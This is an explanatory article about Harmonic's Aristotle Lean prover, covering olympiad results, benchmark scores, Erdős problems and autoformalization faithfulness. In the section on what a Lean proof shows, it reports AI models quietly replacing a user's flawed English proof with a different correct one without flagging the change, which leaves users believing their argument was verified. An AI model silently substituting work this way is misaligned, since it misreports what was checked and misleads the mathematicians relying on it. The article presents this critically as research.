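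Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and revises it until Lean accepts it, whereas Aristotle builds a proof one action at a time. Both use lemmas and feedback from Lean, which suggests that these matter more than which approach a system takes. The OpenAI and DeepMind results also suggest that a model does not need Lean to reason at this level. Achim says Harmonic was "punching well above our weight" given its resources, which may be true, but nobody has published the figures needed to compare the companies on this. Aristotle's clearer advantage is that its proofs did not need human graders.

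All of these systems missed Problem 6. Tenev thinks it is perhaps five times harder than the others even for people, and it needs a kind of spatial reasoning that is difficult to express formally. He said Aristotle had shown "signs of life" on it.

### How formalization repaired Problem 4

Problem 4 concerns an infinite sequence of positive integers. Each term must have at least three proper divisors (divisors smaller than the number itself), and the next term is the sum of the three largest. Contestants must find every possible first term. Starting from 6 works, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the sequence repeats forever. Starting from 20 fails, because 10 + 5 + 4 = 19, which is prime and has only one proper divisor.

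One of Aristotle's informal proofs considered a case in which the next term is smaller than the current one. It concluded that the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing", and that an infinite sequence of positive integers can do this only if it eventually becomes constant. The argument mixes up three things:

- A sequence can fall once and then rise, as in 9, 7, 12.
- A strictly decreasing sequence falls at every step, as in 9, 7, 4. With positive integers, it has to end.
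- A weakly decreasing sequence never rises but may stay level, as in 9, 7, 7, 7. With positive integers, an infinite one must eventually become constant.

The informal proof showed that the sequence falls once, claimed that it is strictly decreasing, and drew the conclusion that follows for a weakly decreasing sequence. All three properties can be called "decreasing" in English, but they are different statements in Lean, and a proof of one does not count as a proof of another.

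To repair the argument, a proof must show that the sequence keeps decreasing. This is easy when a term N is odd, but takes more work when N is even. If N is odd, all its divisors are odd, and the sum of three odd numbers is odd, so all later terms are odd too. The three largest proper divisors of N add up to at most N/3 + N/5 + N/7, or about 0.68N, so every later term is smaller than the one before. Positive integers cannot decrease forever, so no valid sequence contains an odd term.

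Aristotle kept the main idea of its informal proof and filled the gaps while formalizing it. The comments in the final Lean file follow the corrected argument, so they give a sound explanation in English. This illustrates Achim's point that a model can make mistakes and still deliver a correct result. However, Harmonic selected this example and does not report how often Aristotle repairs a flawed proof and how often it has to discard one.

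### False exercises and missing theorems

Aristotle's ability to disprove goals was useful outside the contest. The mathematician Terence Tao maintains a Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, with exercises for readers to prove. Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters, and it found counterexamples to four of the exercises:

- One described the derivative using an error strictly smaller than ε·|x − x₀|. At x = x₀ both sides are zero, so the condition fails even for a constant function.
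- Another gave a formula for the derivative of (x − 2)/(x − 1) without excluding x = 1, where the denominator is zero.
- A third asked readers to prove that 3 is not an isolated point of a set containing 3 and the numbers between 1 and 2. It is isolated.
- The last concerned the least upper bound of a bounded set but forgot to rule out the empty set.

Aristotle proved all the other exercises it received, two of them without needing one of the stated assumptions. Tao's project has since corrected the errors, which were a wrong inequality sign and a missing condition in the Lean files. Harmonic slightly overstates them by calling them "subtle mistakes in a popular textbook". But people do make such mistakes when they write formal statements, and human readers tend to correct them without noticing.

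During training, Aristotle also proved several known theorems that Mathlib lacked, including Niven's theorem and the Gauss–Lucas theorem. Niven's theorem says that 0°, 30° and 90° are the only angles from 0° to 90° with both a rational number of degrees and a rational sine. The Gauss–Lucas theorem says that the roots of a polynomial's derivative lie in the smallest convex region containing the polynomial's own roots. Other people can now build on these proofs in Lean.

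### Later versions

Achim said in February 2026 that Aristotle "now looks quite different" from the IMO version and that many parts had been consolidated and improved. Harmonic has not published a comparable account of the new design, but its product page from October 2026 still describes a search that proposes one step at a time and tries another approach when Lean rejects a step.

Aristotle opened to the public in January 2026. Sharpe (2026), an early user, wrote in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone* that it was quicker at filling in simple missing proofs, "though the proof scripts aren't very nice-looking". Achim replied to ask what Harmonic could improve.

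Aristotle Agent followed in March. It accepts problems in plain English, edits files in a Lean project and can work unattended for up to 24 hours, as *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Touts Autonomous Mathematician As Harmonic Unveils Aristotle Agent* reported. Harmonic said at the time that it led the ProofBench benchmark by 15%.

### Benchmark scores

Aristotle later lost that lead. ProofBench tests whether systems can prove 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, from statements that Lean experts wrote and reviewed. On October 29, 2026, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) listed Aristotle 14th, with 86%. Four systems scored 100%: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Logical Intelligence's specialized prover, AlephProver. Sonnet 5.5 cost an average of 56 cents per problem.

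The test conditions differed, mostly in Aristotle's favor. Aristotle ran on Harmonic's own infrastructure, could write separate lemmas, and had web access that the evaluators could not turn off. The language models had no internet access and had to fit everything into a single proof. Aristotle solved 46 of the 60 problems on which it searched the web and all 40 of the others. It probably searched when a problem was hard, so these numbers do not show whether searching helped.

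Vals AI also reports that Aristotle proved a theorem in algebraic geometry that no language model had proved, developing about 450 lines of supporting theory to do so. The perfect scores of three Claude models imply that they have now proved it too. In less than eight months, general-purpose models went from trailing Harmonic's specialized system to beating it at graduate-level proofs.

VERINA tests proofs about software. Each of its 189 tasks, as Harmonic used them, pairs a short program with a specification and asks for a proof that the program meets it. On December 3, 2025, Harmonic announced a score of 96.8%. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* explains that Aristotle proved 160 of the statements and disproved 23, so it proved about 85% of the programs correct. The announced score counts both proofs and disproofs, which is fair because no system can prove a false statement.

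One disproof involved a program that picks the most frequent numbers in a list. The specification required tied numbers to appear in the order in which they first occur. Aristotle found that the program breaks this rule when it picks the top two numbers from the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4. It confirmed this with `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code. The tactic therefore carries the kind of risk that the September 2026 bug exposed, though that hardly matters for a list of five numbers.

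Ye et al. (2026) report in *VERINA* that OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, completed only 4.9% of the proofs with one attempt at each. o3 is a much older general-purpose model and had far less opportunity to search, so the gap is weak evidence of how Aristotle compares with its current rivals. Logical Intelligence now advertises a score of 100% on VERINA for its *Aleph Prover*. Aristotle's and Aleph Prover's high scores both come from the companies selling them.

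Independent testers have found it difficult to compare Aristotle with other models. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), another software benchmark, could adapt only 100 of its 500 tasks to Aristotle's environment, and those tasks were easier because Aristotle had access to every earlier lemma in the same file. The formalization leaderboard run by Lean is biased against Aristotle because its organizer usually dropped any problem that a single query to Aristotle could solve. In July, Axios' *Harmonic launches new AI math benchmark* (2026) reported that Harmonic is developing an open benchmark with the American Institute of Mathematics, starting with more than 50 number theory problems chosen by mathematicians.

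Aristotle did better on *Formal-AVS*, a set of 60 Lean theorems about statistical methods that let researchers check their results at any time during an experiment. It proved 53 without extra axioms, while general-purpose models given a single attempt proved at most 22. It also showed that three of the statements, which all the other solvers had accepted, were false as written.

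## Whether the checked statement is the intended one: open problems, research papers and code

Lean can confirm a formal statement, but its kernel cannot check whether the statement matches what the writer meant. In autoformalization, an AI model translates an English statement or proof into Lean. The translation is faithful if it means the same as the English.

It is easy to write an unfaithful one by accident. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them stops there, so 3 − 5 comes to 0. Lean therefore accepts this theorem:

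```
theorem never_negative (n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ n - 5 := Nat.zero_le _
```

In ordinary arithmetic, the statement "n − 5 is never negative" is false, because n can be less than 5. A translator who wanted ordinary subtraction should have used the integers, and the kernel would then have rejected every attempted proof.

People translated the 2025 Olympiad problems by hand. Since then, mathematicians and engineers have used Aristotle on questions where a mistranslation is harder to spot.

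### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Bloom had therefore already interpreted the ambiguous ones before anyone wrote them in Lean.

In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on problem 124, and within hours it returned a complete Lean proof. The problem starts with a set of whole-number bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases in the set, with each power of each base used at most once.

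Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page from a collection of open problems written in Lean, gives two versions:

- In the easier version, the list includes the zeroth power of each base, which is 1.
- In the harder version, the list for each base d starts at dᵏ, for some k of at least 1, and the bases have no factor common to all of them.

The condition about common factors is necessary once the 1s are removed. If every base were a multiple of 3, every entry would be too, and no sum of them could equal 100.

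Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed the harder version in 1996. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which produced the easier version. That version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. If the entries are in increasing order and each one is at most 1 plus the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. This is because, if the earlier entries can make every number from 0 to S, adding the next entry, a, to each of those sums makes every number from a to a + S. There is no gap between the two ranges as long as a is at most S + 1.

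The powers of 3, 4 and 7 pass the test:

| Entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + sum of earlier entries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 27 |

They continue to pass, and so does any other set of bases that meets the condition. Let a be the next entry, and for each base d let dᵐ be its smallest power that is at least a. The smaller powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least a − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So a is at most 1 plus the sum of the entries before it.

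Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and the criterion fails at the first entry. No sum makes 5 or 6. Aristotle's proof does not settle the harder question of whether such gaps eventually stop.

Before he knew the details, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, asked for two checks in the Lean community's chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). He wrote that "before everyone goes crazy" someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right. He also wanted someone to check that the problem was not already solved in the literature. If the solution passed both checks, he thought, this was a very rare event.

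Bloom replied within three hours that the proof was correct and solved a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source, but that the problem was about as hard as one from a mathematics competition. He doubted that many people had thought seriously about it in the 30 years it had been open, and he speculated that Erdős had miswritten the harder question. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved one version of the problem but not the original. Terence Tao placed the result in a new category of low-hanging fruit, problems that are unexpectedly easy because their descriptions contain a technical flaw.

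Neither Lean nor Aristotle made a mistake here, and the formal statement was faithful to what Erdős had written in two papers. It took people who knew the problem's history to notice that he may have meant something else.

Buzzard also pointed out that many important questions could not be put to Aristotle. At the time, Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

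### Other uses in research

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to solve problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by AI. Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, the contributor KoishiChan searched the literature, and Sothanaphan translated the Lean proof into English. Erdős had misformulated this problem too. Tao noted that a version in the intended spirit had existed for only a few months, which helps explain why nobody had solved it earlier.

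Problem 1026 concerns the largest sum that some increasing or decreasing subsequence of a list of numbers must reach. Erdős's wording was vague, so contributors to the website first agreed on a precise question. Alexeev then used Aristotle to prove an important case, and other people completed the solution by connecting the problem to a result about packing squares.

Aristotle can also write the formal statement. The Kourovka Notebook is a long-running list of open problems in group theory, and *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes mathematicians asking Aristotle first for the definitions a problem needed and then for the problem in Lean. Most of Aristotle's statements were correct and needed little editing, but some needed revision even though they were logically correct. One question was about a group's outer automorphisms, which are its symmetries when a routine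 kind, called conjugations, is ignored. Aristotle wrote a longer formula about individual symmetries instead of defining this idea, so a group theorist would find the statement harder to compare with the original question.

In the combinatorics paper *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), the authors sometimes left `sorry` in a Lean file and had Aristotle fill the gaps, usually without hints. At other times they supplied an informal proof with the unfinished file, and Aristotle translated the proof into Lean. They write that automation "only affects developer productivity, and not the trust model". This is right for filling gaps, because the statement is already fixed and any accepted proof will do, but it holds for translation only if a person then reads the resulting definitions and theorem statements.

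### What a Lean proof shows about an English one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that when Aristotle is given an English proof and returns a Lean proof of the same theorem, this does not show that the English proof was correct. Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of it, in which they factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and stated that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the false one gives −1, but the expression equals 1.

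They asked an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra Ultra, to write this argument in Lean. It found the right factorization and returned a valid proof. A proof of this kind might look like this:

```
theorem nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line beginning `have` contains the correction. If it used the false factorization, the tactic `ring`, which checks algebraic identities, would fail. So Lean catches the mistake, but the model fixes it before the user sees anything. A user who learns only that the theorem passed may still believe the English version.

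Bastounis and colleagues separate two tasks that are both called autoformalization. The first is finding any Lean proof of a theorem whose statement is already faithful, using the English proof as a guide. The second is translating a whole text, including its definitions, lemmas and arguments, so that each part keeps its meaning. A model that only has to produce a proof the kernel accepts is doing the first, easier task, and if the English proof is wrong, the model has an incentive to find a different one.

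They found the same thing in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the English paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean lemma needs m + 5, so it proves less. The two versions also differ in a bound on the fluid's pressure and in the argument for it. The critics accept that the Lean theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the English proof is wrong. They argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. A mathematician who relies on the four-derivative lemma cannot cite the Lean file as support for it.

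They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical English is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This result rules out a perfect translator, but it does not give an error rate for ordinary papers.

Their examples all use OpenAI's models, but the argument also applies to Aristotle, which repaired its own flawed draft of Olympiad Problem 4. In a Hacker News thread posted by cod1r, *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a Harmonic employee wrote that a successful translation into Lean is "a strong vote of confidence" in the English proof. The strength of this evidence depends on how often Aristotle also succeeds with flawed proofs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it formalizes 90% of sound proofs and 30% of flawed proofs of true theorems. Success is then three times as likely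 for a sound proof as for a flawed one. If a better version formalizes 95% of the sound proofs and 80% of the flawed ones, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the user learns very little from a success. The better Aristotle gets at repairing proofs, the weaker this evidence becomes. The employee also claimed that a Lean proof leaves no doubt if the statement is right. Better repair doesn't weaken that claim, though there is a small risk of kernel bugs.

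Sothanaphan avoided part of the difficulty with problem 728 by writing the English version from the finished Lean proof. As Bastounis and colleagues reply, someone still has to check that the two match, but the English at least describes an argument that Lean has accepted, and a reader can compare them step by step.

### Measuring faithfulness

The largest test of Aristotle's translations is in *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a competitor. It tested 40 systems, including the competitor's own, on 771 theorems with English proofs. Each system had to write both the theorem and the proof in Lean. Claude translated 700 of the theorems into English from the library of Mizar, an older proof checker. The other 71 came from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. None of the 771 had a public Lean version that a system could copy.

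Each system had four attempts per theorem. Lean checked whether the file compiled, and two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether the theorem kept its meaning. Each judge compared the Lean statement with the Mizar original, then separately translated the Lean statement back into English and compared that with the English question. All four verdicts had to be favorable. The textbook theorems had no Mizar original, so the judges made only the English comparison.

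| System | Compiled | Complete, with a faithful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| AIProver | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| AIProver with Claude Code | 100% | 79.8% |

Most of Aristotle's shortfall comes from files that did not compile. Among the theorems for which it produced at least one file that compiled, it met the full standard on 43%, close to Claude Code's 45%, though Aristotle's theorems were probably easier. For every system except the last, more than half of the theorems that compiled failed the full standard, so compiling is a poor measure of success.

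The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the judges are language models, and requiring four favorable verdicts will reject some good translations. Jana and colleagues also did not score whether the Lean proofs followed the English ones, because they know of no reliable way to check this. The test therefore measures only whether the statements are faithful, and does not answer the question Bastounis and colleagues raise about proofs.

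Smaller studies show Aristotle failing in a safer way. Lau (2026), in *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gave it the Grasshopper problem, the hardest at the 2009 Olympiad. A grasshopper must make n jumps of different lengths to the right, in any order, without landing on any of n − 1 forbidden points, none of which is the end point. Lau supplied a detailed prompt and reports no further guidance. After about eight hours, Aristotle had proved four lemmas about swapping two neighboring jumps, but it left the main theorem as `sorry`. It had not found the counting argument that would turn these lemmas into a proof.

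Its formal statement differed slightly from the original, allowing any number of forbidden points below n and allowing 0 to be one of them. Both changes make the theorem more general, so a proof would still have covered the Olympiad problem. In problem 124, however, the proof was of an easier version and did not cover the harder one.

A test on two whole research papers ended similarly. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a rival system, Aristotle worked on one paper for 40 hours and wrote 751 lines with two `sorry` placeholders, both at the deepest points of the argument. On the other it spent 24 hours and delivered 24 lines whose only theorem was a `sorry`. LeanMarathon completed both. Aristotle's reports identified what was missing, and software can search a file for `sorry`, but it can't find an unfaithful definition the same way.

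### C programs and chip designs

Checking software avoids part of the problem, because a program is already in a formal language. In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to C and to Verilog, a language for describing chips. A fixed compiler, rather than an AI model, translates the code into Lean. The user supplies a property the code should have, or describes it in English and lets the AI write it. Aristotle then reports the property as proved, refuted or unresolved.

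The compiler removes the risk that an AI translator will replace a difficult program with one that is easier to verify, much as GPT-6 replaced the false factorization. A compiler follows the same rules every time, so engineers can test those rules once and reuse them. They still have to trust that the compiler represents C and Verilog correctly.

A formal proof does not ensure that the specification is right. Suppose an engineer wants to verify a C function that sorts a list of numbers, and the AI writes the property "the output is in increasing order, with ties allowed". A function that overwrites every number with zero has that property. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. An expert would know to add this, but an engineer who sees only the word "proved" would not know it was missing.

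A proof's assumptions can create a similar gap. A 32-bit integer in C usually runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart that fits. A proof that an absolute-value function is correct must assume the input is never that value, and every program that calls the function then has to avoid it. If the assumptions contradict each other, such as by requiring an input to be both above 10 and below 5, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about the code, because no input meets them.

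A refutation is often easier to use, since it can include an input the engineer can try on the real program. It may still reveal a bad specification rather than a bug in the program, as many of Aristotle's disproofs on the VERINA benchmark did.

The available accounts of the product in use come from Harmonic and its users, and involve the AI chip company Tensordyne, the open-source C library LibTomMath and the DIII-D fusion facility. LibTomMath does arithmetic on integers too large for a processor to handle directly, so ordinary arithmetic provides much of its specification. For example, the addition function should return the sum. The specification also has to cover what happens when the computer runs out of memory. At DIII-D, an engineer says Aristotle reproduced a plasma-control algorithm. A proof could establish that the new code computes the same thing as the old, but whether the algorithm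 keeps the plasma under control depends on the physics, which neither the compiler nor the kernel can check.
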